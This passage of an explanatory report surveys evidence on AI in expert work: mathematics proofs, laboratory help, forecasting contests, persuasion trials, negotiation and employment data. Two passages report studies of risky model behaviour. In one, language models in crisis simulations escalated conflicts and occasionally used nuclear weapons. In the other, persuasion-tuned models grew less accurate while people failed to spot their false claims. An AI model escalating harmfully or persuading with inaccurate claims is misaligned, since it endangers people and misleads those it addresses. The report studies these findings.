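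It is unclear how much these results show about transfer. OpenAI says that the model behind the Erdős result was a general-purpose one, not one trained specifically for mathematics. But developers train general-purpose models heavily on mathematics, because computers can check the answers. Using number theory in geometry is a fairly near form of transfer, since both are branches of mathematics and the model had presumably read about both. Two statements from OpenAI concern transfer beyond mathematics, but neither reports a measurement of it. The company argues that keeping a long argument coherent and connecting distant ideas would also help in biology and medicine. Alexander Wei, one of its researchers, told Scientific American that his team used general-purpose methods in a mathematics contest in the hope that they would apply elsewhere.

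Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, draws a more limited conclusion in a comment Mowshowitz quotes. He expects the methods to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test". He also argues that the Riemann proof counters the suspicion that AI had solved only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, because people had named this problem in advance. That is a good reply to the worry about unreported failures in mathematics, but it doesn't help with sciences where tests are slow or inconclusive.

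### Persuading colleagues

Alpöge released no human-readable paper. Written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres. Experts could not understand the outline on his website, and one told Quanta Magazine that "the only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization".

Lean gave mathematicians confidence that the theorem is true but didn't help them understand it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London as saying, "We don't even know why the theorem is true". It also describes a lecture in which the mathematician Terence Tao argued that his field should give less credit for finding proofs and more for digesting them, so that a theorem is eventually "given its right proof rather than its first proof". AI may well become good at digesting proofs too, but for the Erdős result, outside mathematicians checked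 the model's argument and wrote a companion paper to explain it.

Colleagues also want someone to take responsibility. David Holmes, a co-author of the Leiden Declaration on AI in mathematics, told Quanta Magazine that an author traditionally has the idea, writes the text, answers questions about it and would be embarrassed by a mistake. He thinks a language model cannot fill all these roles. Thousands of mathematicians have signed the declaration, which reserves credit and responsibility for people. Mathematicians still use AI, and about half of new mathematics papers disclose that it contributed.

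Even an undisputed proof can lead to a dispute over credit. In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem by proving that the equations for three-dimensional fluid flow can break down in finite time. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the announcement raised questions about outside mathematicians' unpublished research. If scientists fear that an AI laboratory may benefit from ideas they type into its products, they may keep their best unpublished work away from AI.

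Most sciences have nothing like Lean. A biologist who reports that a drug slows the growth of tumour cells must persuade colleagues that the cells were not contaminated, that the measurements were sound and that the effect was not due to chance. Other laboratories may need months to repeat the experiment. Persuading colleagues in those fields depends much more on their trust in the people who did the work.

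### Hypotheses and laboratory work

General models can produce hypotheses that survive a first laboratory test. *Towards an AI co-scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system in which several agents, all running on the general model Gemini 2.0, propose, criticise and rank ideas. The system suggested existing drugs that might treat a form of leukaemia, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory. It also proposed an explanation of how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Researchers at Imperial College London had already reached the same explanation by experiment but had not published it.

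Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) report on Robin, a system that suggested treating a common cause of blindness with ripasudil, a glaucoma drug. People ran the experiments on cells, and Robin analysed the data and proposed what to test next.

These results on forming hypotheses, designing experiments and analysing data are encouraging, but they come from a few selected cases. In the Google study, experts helped choose which drugs to test, and the system may have got part of the answer from the Imperial researchers' earlier papers. Most drugs that work on cells in a dish never become treatments.

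A larger experiment tested whether AI could help beginners do the physical work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which ran for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Participants attempted five laboratory tasks that together represent the main steps of making a virus from genetic material. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

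*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference could easily be due to chance.

With groups of this size and a completion rate of 6.6 percent without AI, the trial had a good chance of detecting a difference in completion only if the rate with AI exceeded about 20 percent. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the trial organisers' own summary, adds that the group with AI did better on 16 of 17 more detailed measures. Seventeen tosses of a fair coin would produce 16 or more heads only about once in 7,300 tries. But the measures were not independent, because the same people contributed to all of them and a few quick learners could have raised many scores at once. The results therefore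 make a small benefit from AI quite plausible, but not a dramatic one.

The models had done much better on written tests. One of the trial's researchers, writing for METR (2026), recalls that OpenAI's o3 had outperformed 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. AI also helps beginners considerably with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with language models did significantly better across several sets of biology questions than novices with only the internet, and sometimes outperformed experts.

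A beginner in a laboratory has to handle tiny volumes of liquid, keep samples sterile and notice when something looks wrong. A model that can give the right procedure may not detect that the person following it has touched the wrong surface. This resembles the sim-to-real gap that Lee described, but here the gap is between written knowledge and practical laboratory work.

The trial is weaker evidence about whether AI could replace scientists. It measured what mid-2025 models added to novices' work, but many senior scientists leave bench work to skilled technicians. An AI that planned good experiments for those technicians might be very valuable even if it couldn't teach a beginner to use a pipette. The models are also several generations old.

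### A specialised model for hurricanes

AI can also succeed in a science without any general capability. Google DeepMind's hurricane model, which the company described in *Nature* in August 2026, learned from weather data and only makes forecasts. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center ranks the model among its best tools.

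Michael Lowry's *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (2026) compares the model's forecasts with the centre's official ones for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30 percent five days ahead, and predicted their strength about as well.

This is a success for what Ngo calls the task-based approach. It also shows that a field can provide good training data without repeatable experiments. Meteorologists can't rerun a hurricane, but they have recorded the weather in a consistent form for decades, and they can check a forecast for Thursday on Thursday. Drug development has far fewer completed cases, and each can take years.

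The model forecasts well but does only one part of a meteorologist's job. It cannot decide which part of the atmosphere deserves study, question readings from a faulty instrument or persuade a mayor to evacuate a town. But a general model could use it as a tool, as human forecasters do. General AI might therefore be able to work in some sciences without predicting as well as the best specialised systems, provided it can judge when to use them and whether their predictions are reliable.

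### Whether experiments set the pace

In July 2025, AI won gold at a mathematics contest for school pupils. Sixteen months later, in November 2026, it proved the Riemann hypothesis. Mowshowitz notes that as recently as July 2026, forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that the hypothesis would be resolved in the 2040s, and that just before the announcement they still predicted 2035.

The speed is partly due to developers being able to divide mathematical work among many agents. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents on the Navier–Stokes problem and solved it in 88 hours. If all of them ran throughout, that is about 100 years of continuous work for one agent. In biology, by contrast, adding agents does not shorten the time an experiment must wait for a cell culture to grow.

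AI's success has so far spread most clearly to technical work that can be tested quickly. An attack on a cipher, like a proof, either works or fails. The three working electronic devices that Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 designed are a step towards physical science, but engineers can simulate a circuit accurately before building it and test it in seconds afterwards. The evidence from biology is more limited, partly because studies there are slow. The trial with novices ended in August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026, when newer models were already in use.

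Some people conclude that experiments, and not thinking, will limit AI's effect on most sciences. Suppose experiments take up a share *f* of a project's time and thinking takes up the rest. If AI makes the thinking *a* times faster and reduces the time spent on experiments by a factor of *k*, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*)/*a* + *f*/*k*)

The table assumes that thinking becomes ten times faster.

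| Share of time spent on experiments | Experiments unchanged | Half the time on experiments | A fifth of the time on experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 times | – | – |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 5.6 times | 8.3 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 6.7 times |
| 80% | 1.2 times | 2.4 times | 5.6 times |

If experiments take 80 percent of a project's time and AI cannot reduce them, even instant thinking would make the project only 1.25 times faster. But the last two columns show how much scientists could gain by choosing experiments better. Suppose 10 of 1,000 chemicals have a useful effect. A chemist who tests them in random order will need 91 tests on average to find the first. If AI produces a shortlist of 50 that contains five of the 10 useful ones, the average falls to between eight and nine tests.

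Choosing experiments better cannot remove every delay. To test whether a treatment prevents relapse for two years, researchers have to follow patients for two years. An AI must also learn which experiments are worth doing, and slow experiments give it few results to learn from. Scientists can partly relax both limits by running experiments in parallel and by recording failures as carefully as successes, which would give the AI more data. Both measures cost money, and patients, animals and laboratory space are scarce.

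The need for experiments therefore limits some sciences much more than others, and it hardly limits mathematics. Better judgement matters most where researchers currently waste many tests. In chemistry or materials science, where a laboratory can test many candidates cheaply, a good AI might shorten projects several times over, but a trial that must follow patients for years would still take years.

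## Evidence from politics and public decisions

A biology experiment may give a result in weeks, but a pension reform may take twenty years to show its effects, and by then so much else will have changed that economists may still disagree about what the reform did. Researchers therefore can't check an AI's political decisions the way the program Lean checks its mathematical proofs, but they can test some parts of political work separately.

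| Part of the work | Best available test | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting events | Contests on real future events | The best AI systems are about level with the best people |
| Persuading | Randomised experiments | AI beats human experts in text conversations with strangers |
| Negotiating | Games and simulated bargaining | Good results in one game, little evidence from real talks |
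| Analysing policy | "If we do this, what happens?" forecasts | AI did worse than on ordinary forecasts in late 2025 |
| Judging people and coalitions | Predicting votes | No comparable test covers years of alliance-building |
| Holding authority | None | This depends on law and consent as well as skill |

### Forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus runs a seasonal contest, the Metaculus Cup, with about fifty questions, including some on elections and wars (Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026)). An AI came third in spring 2026, and in September one won for the first time (Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026)). Robert de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on political questions. In *Tetlock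 Among the Machines* (2026), he says they have come close.

The scores depend on *p*, the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the peer score, which compares a forecaster with everyone else who answered the question:

peer score = 100 × (ln *p* − the average of ln *p* for the other forecasters)

Suppose one forecaster gives a government an 80 percent chance of surviving a confidence vote, and her only rival gives it 60 percent. She scores 29 points if the government survives and −69 if it falls. If such governments survive 80 percent of the time, she gains about nine points per question on average. Forecasters lose heavily for overconfidence under this rule, so they do best by stating the probability they believe.

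Metaculus ranks contestants by their total score and gives zero for a skipped question, which favours bots that answer everything. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that a simple bot Metaculus built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 came 33rd of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd among the 54 who answered most of the questions. With only about fifty questions, luck also strongly affects who wins.

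A separate Metaculus series compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots. Metaculus chooses the bots by their results on other questions, hides the professionals' forecasts from the bots, and combines each team's predictions. The head-to-head score works like a peer score between the two teams. The last column of the table converts this score into a probability. It shows the chance the bots would have given an event that happened, if the professionals had given it 70 percent.

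| Season | Bots' score per question | Bots' equivalent of a 70% forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

The summer result is a statistical tie, but the figures in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) imply a margin of error of about six points either way, so the teams may not be equally good. Four of the ten professionals also beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring. The change since 2025 is much too large to be noise.

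Results from ForecastBench, another contest, are similar. In July 2026, several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. However, the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions.

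Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets, and entrants receive the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, objects that no entrant, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten that price by August. An AI that stayed close to the price could therefore match the superforecasters without much judgement of its own. This objection doesn't apply to ForecastBench's other questions, which are about data such as economic statistics. In early results on those questions, 17 AI entries ranked above the superforecasters.

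Forecasting skill seems to come largely from general capability. Most leading bots run on ordinary commercial models, with added software that organises research and combines several forecasts. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) estimates that ordinary models are only about six months behind these specialised systems. But developers may have trained their models on forecasting questions, so the results are uncertain evidence that general capability transfers to forecasting.

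### Forecasting American politics

In the summer of 2026, Bright Line Watch, which monitors American democracy, compared political forecasts from political scientists, Metaculus users and three AI systems (*A Partial Democratic Rebound?*, 2026). Most of the events had not yet been decided, so the comparison could not show who was most accurate, but it did show differences in how people and AI handled evidence.

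One question asked whether a senior military leader on active duty would join an election campaign or take a civilian executive post. Metaculus users put the chance at 7 percent. Two of the AI systems put it at 99 and 100 percent because they noticed that a former vice admiral had already filed to run for Congress and that her recent service met the question's rules. Metaculus then resolved the question as yes. AI systems also found the government contract that settled another question.

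On four other questions, one or more AI systems gave high probabilities because of evidence that Bright Line Watch considered insufficient. One system was 98 percent sure that a state had lost a law protecting people from lawsuits meant to silence them, while Metaculus users put the chance at 3 percent. The systems had searched thoroughly but sometimes misjudged whether a fact met the exact terms of the question. An official who relied on them for monitoring would learn of some events early but also get some false alarms.

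Both people and AI have been poor at forecasting AI itself. Alexander reports that in early summer, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5 percent chance of solving one of the seven famous Millennium Problems in mathematics during 2026. OpenAI announced its proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, that September. Forecasters' good average scores may therefore be a poor guide to their accuracy in fields that change unusually fast, where governments often need forecasts most.

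### Predicting what a policy would do

A finance minister usually needs to know whether unemployment will rise if she cuts a tax, not just whether it will rise. The Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on such conditional questions about a year before Alexander's November article, and the models did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The experts Alexander interviewed expected gradual improvement and thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions.

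Even a perfect conditional forecast can mislead a policymaker. Suppose the economy is equally likely to be weak or strong before an election. The opposition has an 80 percent chance of winning if the economy is weak and a 40 percent chance if it is strong. Whoever wins, the chance of a recession the following year is 70 percent if the economy was weak and 20 percent if it was strong.

| Election result | Chance that the economy was already weak | Chance of a recession next year |
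|---|---|---|
| The opposition wins | 67% | 53% |
| The government wins | 25% | 33% |

In this example, a correct forecaster would report that the risk of recession is 20 points higher if the opposition wins, even though its victory has no effect on the economy. To estimate the real effect, a forecaster has to compare cases that differ only in who wins. Alexander describes a proposal to have AI forecast many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team but manageable for software. The method still fails if it leaves out a factor that matters.

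Causal forecasts are also hard to check, because nobody can rerun an election. The Forecasting Research Institute is trying a substitute, *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play the game forward many times to see what the decision caused. An AI that failed to predict these effects would probably do badly with real policies too. Success would be weaker evidence, since real voters and companies are much less predictable than the rules of a game.

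### Persuasion

Two large projects led by Kobi Hackenburg, a researcher at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, have measured how well AI changes people's political opinions. The first, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), tested 19 models on 707 political issues with 76,977 people. Extra training for persuasion increased the models' effect by as much as 51 percent, and better instructions by as much as 27 percent. Making the models larger or tailoring messages to each person mattered less. Models were most persuasive when they supplied a lot of information, and methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

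The second project compared AI with experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political.

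| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The last row shows results for the 43 who returned after practising against the AI that had beaten them and seeing what it would have written in their place. In the first two experiments, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

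A fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants donate any part of a £1 bonus after a conversation about the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control group, professional canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage came mostly from speed. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters needed about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write messages as short and as slow as a debater's, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to 12. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants mostly could not tell when a persuader's claims were false.

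The experiment therefore provides little evidence that AI understands voters better than the most skilled human persuaders. An AI would need about two minutes to say 294 words aloud, so it might lose much of its advantage in a spoken conversation, although Hackenburg and colleagues did not test speech. They also cite studies in which video added little to the effect of political messages, so people may not gain much by appearing in person.

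When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Repeated conversations might preserve more of the effect, but nobody has shown this yet. A lasting shift of 1.9 points on an agreement scale also doesn't mean that 1.9 percent of votes would change, since most people can come to like a policy slightly more without changing the party they support.

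These results still matter for displacement, because a campaign or charity that persuades people by text could replace many of its human writers with a general model and a set of instructions. The experiments provide less evidence about replacing a candidate or a trusted local organiser, because all the conversations were between strangers. Hackenburg and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced politicians or negotiators might have done better than the people they tested.

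### Negotiation, Diplomacy and crises

Negotiators need to persuade people whose interests conflict with their own and who may break their promises. The board game Diplomacy tests this skill well. Seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate privately and then reveal their moves simultaneously, and no rule makes them keep their agreements. In 2022, Meta presented Cicero, an AI that played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

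Cicero combined a language model with a planning program that predicted what the other players would do and chose moves. The language model wrote messages to fit the plan. Meta trained Cicero on records of human Diplomacy games, so it was an example of the task-based approach. It showed that an AI could coordinate language with strategy among people who did not trust one another. But the rules never changed, each game ended within hours, and a player who lost an ally could start over in the next game.

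General models can also bargain without special training. Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2025 on a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI negotiators, which then held more than 100,000 negotiations with one another. Agents with a warm manner tended to get better results. The competition did not show how the agents would do against an experienced trade negotiator, who also has to satisfy a divided government at home.

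Crisis simulations have been less reassuring. In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had language models control eight imaginary countries. All five models they tested tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Those models are several generations old, and the simulation included no human leaders for comparison. The study is a useful warning about those models, but it provides little evidence about whether today's models would handle a crisis better or worse than a cabinet.

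Real crises are hard to use as tests because a model may have been trained on accounts of how they ended. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites research showing that instructing a model to ignore the outcome does not reliably solve this problem. The paper therefore examines how models reason about a crisis as it unfolds, using only the information available at each moment. This is closer to an adviser's work than analyzing a past crisis, though a model can reason coherently from incomplete reports and still recommend the wrong action.

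### Building a coalition

A party leader who wants to pass a controversial law must know which members will vote for it, what the others want, and whose promises are reliable. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* mentions a benchmark that tests the first of these skills by having models predict votes in the United Nations Security Council. Researchers could run a similar test in a national parliament by having models and party whips predict every vote for a year, then comparing their log scores.

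Such a contest would measure knowledge of a coalition, but not the ability to create one. Members may support a leader because she helped them in a difficult campaign eight years ago, kept a secret, or took the blame for a mistake. An AI could recommend all of these actions, but members would probably trust the person who took them. There are tests of AI forecasting and persuasion, but there may be no comparable test of an AI's ability to build alliances over years.

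Good forecasts and persuasive messages therefore don't show that AI could do what Lyndon Johnson did. Simonton's work on presidents also suggests that governing well and winning elections take partly different qualities. But the lack of evidence doesn't prove that AI is incapable of this work. A general model that could remember years of dealings and learn from them might become very good at it, and a leader could use the model's advice long before researchers could measure its ability.

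### Competence and legitimacy

Competence is the ability to do a job well, while legitimacy is a recognised right to do it. In most professions, the two are closely linked. A hospital lets a surgeon operate because she has shown that she can. But voters may elect an inexperienced candidate over a capable one, and the winner still has the right to govern.

Elections also settle disagreements that skill cannot. A good forecaster may be able to estimate how much a carbon tax would cut emissions and raise heating bills, but the forecast does not determine how large a rise is acceptable or who should pay. Such disagreements also make domain competence hard to define in politics, because rival politicians don't accept a common standard for good work. They may agree that a speech was effective or a forecast accurate and still disagree about whether the government was any good.

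Albania has come closest to giving an AI a ministerial post. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella, a virtual assistant that already helped people use government services online, as a "minister" responsible for public procurement. He presented it as a way to prevent corruption. The decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a person was still accountable for its work. The appointment shows what a government was willing to announce, but not whether Diella does the job well. To find that out, auditors would have to compare prices and the numbers of bidders and successful legal challenges with those for similar contracts that officials handled.

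Governments more often use AI as an assistant. In 2025, Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said that he used chatbots for a second opinion. In a British trial of Microsoft's Copilot with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. This figure measures time saved on office work, not the quality of public decisions.

### Advisers without an office

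Legal barriers may matter less than they appear, because advisers can shape decisions without holding office. A minister who takes 40 decisions in a 30-hour week has 45 minutes for each. If AI helps her department prepare 120 decisions, she has 15 minutes for each. She still signs everything, but she will more often have to accept the AI's options and its summary of the evidence. Voters can remove the minister for a bad decision, but they may never learn how much of it came from the AI.

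The persuasion experiments make this concern more serious. Participants could rarely identify false claims, and many changed their minds when given a stream of plausible facts. A minister is better protected than someone in an online survey, since she has officials who can check the facts and opponents who want to expose mistakes. That protection weakens if they all consult the same model.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every side has equal access to the best persuasive AI, the companies that supply it gain power because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. Similarly, a company whose model advises many governments could influence them through the model's habits of judgement, even if the company didn't intend to and nobody chose it for that role.

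Governments can limit the influence of AI advice by keeping records of it, consulting several models from different developers, and requiring officials to explain decisions in their own words. These steps take time, which reduces the savings from using AI. A government that skips them could keep all its ministers but employ far fewer of the analysts, speechwriters and researchers who used to advise them.

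## What employment and usage records show so far

AI could lead a government to employ fewer analysts, or a law firm to stop recruiting trainees, without replacing ministers or partners. Employment records can show such changes even where nobody has tested AI on the work. A firm adopts AI when its staff start using it, and its productivity rises if they then produce more in the same time. AI displaces workers only if the firm needs fewer of them. By late 2026, there was far more evidence of adoption than of displacement.

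### How researchers measure exposure

Payroll records contain job titles but don't say who uses AI. Researchers therefore estimate each occupation's exposure, meaning how much of its work AI could do or speed up. A widely used measure, which Tyna Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, starts from the task lists in the O*NET database. For each task, raters (people in one version, GPT-4 in another) judge whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. A task counts fully if the model could do this alone, and half if it would need extra software built around it. In its simplest form, the measure is

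exposure = (*D* + 0.5 × *S*) / *N*

where *D* is the number of tasks the model could speed up alone, *S* the number that need extra software, and *N* the total. An occupation with 20 tasks, of which six are in the first group and eight in the second, has an exposure of 0.5.

Other measures use records of what people ask AI to do. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) distinguishes theoretical exposure from observed exposure, which is the share of an occupation's tasks that people already do with Claude.

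High exposure to AI doesn't imply that workers will be displaced. If AI halves the time a developer needs to write a program, employers need half as many developers for the same amount of software, but just as many if they want twice as much. Exposure also doesn't measure which tasks are indispensable. Even if a model could write all of an anaesthetist's reports, the hospital would still need an anaesthetist in the operating theatre.

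### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It follows a fixed set of firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers, from January 2021 to June 2026, and divides occupations into five groups by exposure.

They found no widespread displacement. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment rose by about 6 percent in the whole sample and about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Workers aged 22 to 25 were the exception. Their employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. The shortfall compared with keeping pace is

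1 − 0.89 / 1.10 ≈ 0.19

or 19 percent, up from 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

Employers mostly hired fewer young people and did not dismiss more of them. Young workers in exposed jobs became less likely to leave or lose their jobs after 2022. Base pay changed little, but the records exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid, exposed occupations.

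The losses were largest in occupations where Claude users mostly hand over whole tasks. In occupations where they mostly work through tasks with Claude, employment was flat or rising, especially for older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge that people can write down and teach than knowledge that comes from experience. New graduates have mostly the first kind, much of which language models learn in pretraining.

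The study does not establish that AI caused the gap, so the researchers checked several other explanations. The table uses data from firms with records since 2018 and compares the most exposed group with the least exposed.

| What the comparison adjusts for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points |
| Remote work | −15.2 points |
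| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 points |
| All three | −8.0 points |

Adjusting for education makes the most difference, and the last estimate is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Jobs exposed to AI tend to require degrees, so the unadjusted estimates may reflect something else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI replaces what universities teach, adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. The data are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

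Employment in exposed occupations had also grown unusually fast early in the pandemic and then fallen relative to other jobs. By November 2022 it had returned to about its earlier relative level, but the decline continued for more than three years after that.

The gap is also much smaller in the US Census Bureau's large American Community Survey, at about 2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13 in the payroll data. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 21 and 23 points, but disagree on education, health and public administration. The 19 percent shortfall is therefore a poor estimate for the American economy as a whole, though it may be about right for much office work.

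### Little change in Danish earnings and hours

Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI, at 7,000 Danish workplaces, in late 2023 and 2024. They linked the answers to official employment records and used difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed for those who adopted AI with how they changed for others.

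In their 2026 update, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard report that most employers in exposed occupations had introduced chatbots. Workers reported productivity benefits and had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, they could rule out average effects on earnings or recorded hours larger than 2 percent. They also found no effect in early-career jobs or among intensive users. Some adopters moved into better-paid occupations, but too few to change average earnings.

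### Why the results differ

Timing explains only part of the difference. The 2 percent limit applies to the end of 2024, when models were much weaker than in June 2026, but the American payroll gap was already about 13 points by 2024.

The American researchers compare occupations, so the gap they find also reflects anything else that affected exposed occupations in those years. The Danish researchers compare adopters with non-adopters, so they would miss a fall in trainee hiring if AI caused it at every employer in an occupation, including those that hadn't introduced AI yet.

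Average results can also hide losses among young workers. If workers aged 22 to 25 make up a tenth of an occupation, a 19 percent shortfall among them lowers total employment by only 1.9 percent, slightly too little for a test that only detects effects above 2 percent. This is a weaker explanation for the Danish study's results, however, because that study also looked at early-career jobs separately.

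Hiring cycles also matter. Since 2022, American employers have both hired and dismissed fewer people, which is harder on graduates looking for a first job than on people who already have one. However, the gap also appears in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21. Interest rates are a less likely cause. They began rising in March 2022, shortly before ChatGPT appeared. But AI-exposed occupations are on average less sensitive to interest rates than jobs such as construction, and the gap kept widening after rates started to fall.

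A third study, *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), differs from both. It found slower wage growth after 2023 in American occupations exposed to AI, but no effect on employment. The wage effect was largest among low-paid service workers and absent among top earners, so it is little evidence about experts. The paper comes from Apollo, an investment company. Its data combine workers of all ages, which could hide a fall in graduate hiring.

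Based on the American evidence, AI has probably reduced entry-level hiring in some exposed occupations. The size of the effect is very uncertain. Neither main study found experienced professionals losing work.

### Who uses AI at work

The most detailed records of adoption come from AI companies, which benefit from showing that use is growing and that workers gain from it. Their data still help show which occupations use AI most. According to Anthropic, computer and mathematical work makes up about 30 percent of Claude's use but 4 percent of American jobs. Management makes up 4 percent of sessions but 7 percent of jobs. Yet 23 percent of the users who answered Anthropic's survey were managers, so many of them probably use Claude for things other than managing. Respondents often named judgement and management as abilities that AI lacked.

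AI use is spreading across more tasks, though programming is still the most common use. Anthropic (2026) examined a week of use in February, and The Decoder reports that the ten most common tasks made up 19 percent of activity on Claude's website and apps, down from 24 percent three months earlier.

OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published in December, reports that businesses are also sending more of their work to the strongest models. Between April and November, requests to these models rose 3.5-fold per active business user, while all requests rose 1.4-fold, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Technical staff used the strongest models more than people in sales or administration did.

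OpenAI also compared how much a new model had improved on GDPval tasks with how quickly each department's use of the strongest models grew. The correlation across 19 departments was 0.34. With so few departments, the true value could be from about −0.14 to 0.69, so the result is weak evidence that better test scores lead to more use.

Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating longer tasks, began as a product for programmers. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that between August 2025 and early June 2026, the number of non-developer users grew 137-fold among individuals and 189-fold in organisations. Both user counts started near zero. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that in June, fewer than 1 percent of individual users and 17.3 percent of those in organisations had used Codex in the previous four weeks. In organisations, the average engineer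 produced 26.8 percent of their AI output with Codex, compared with 1.9 percent for the average legal worker.

Codex spread much faster inside OpenAI. The company's legal and recruiting staff hardly used it in January 2026, but by early April it produced about 20 percent of their AI output, and within another month about 75 percent. OpenAI had no limits on use and ran training sessions, so slow adoption by lawyers elsewhere may reflect security rules and habits as much as limits in the model's ability. But heavy use at OpenAI doesn't show that the legal work was good or that the company needed fewer lawyers.

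AI also lets people do parts of other people's jobs. In *Work at the Frontier*, Chin and Richmond (2026) classified American workers' messages to ChatGPT and found that 43.5 percent of those about occupation-specific tasks concerned an occupation other than the user's own. OpenAI's *How AI is expanding what people do at work* (2026) gives the example of a salesperson who explores customer data that might once have gone to an analyst. If this happens often, the analyst could lose work without using AI. A study like the Danish one, which compares adopters with non-adopters, would count the analyst as a non-adopter and so understate the harm.

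### Software as the leading case

Software should show the effects of AI before other professions, because models program very well and programmers have already changed how they work. Lee writes that programmers increasingly describe the code they want and have AI write it. He also notes that the industry has not had the mass unemployment many people expected once models reached human ability.

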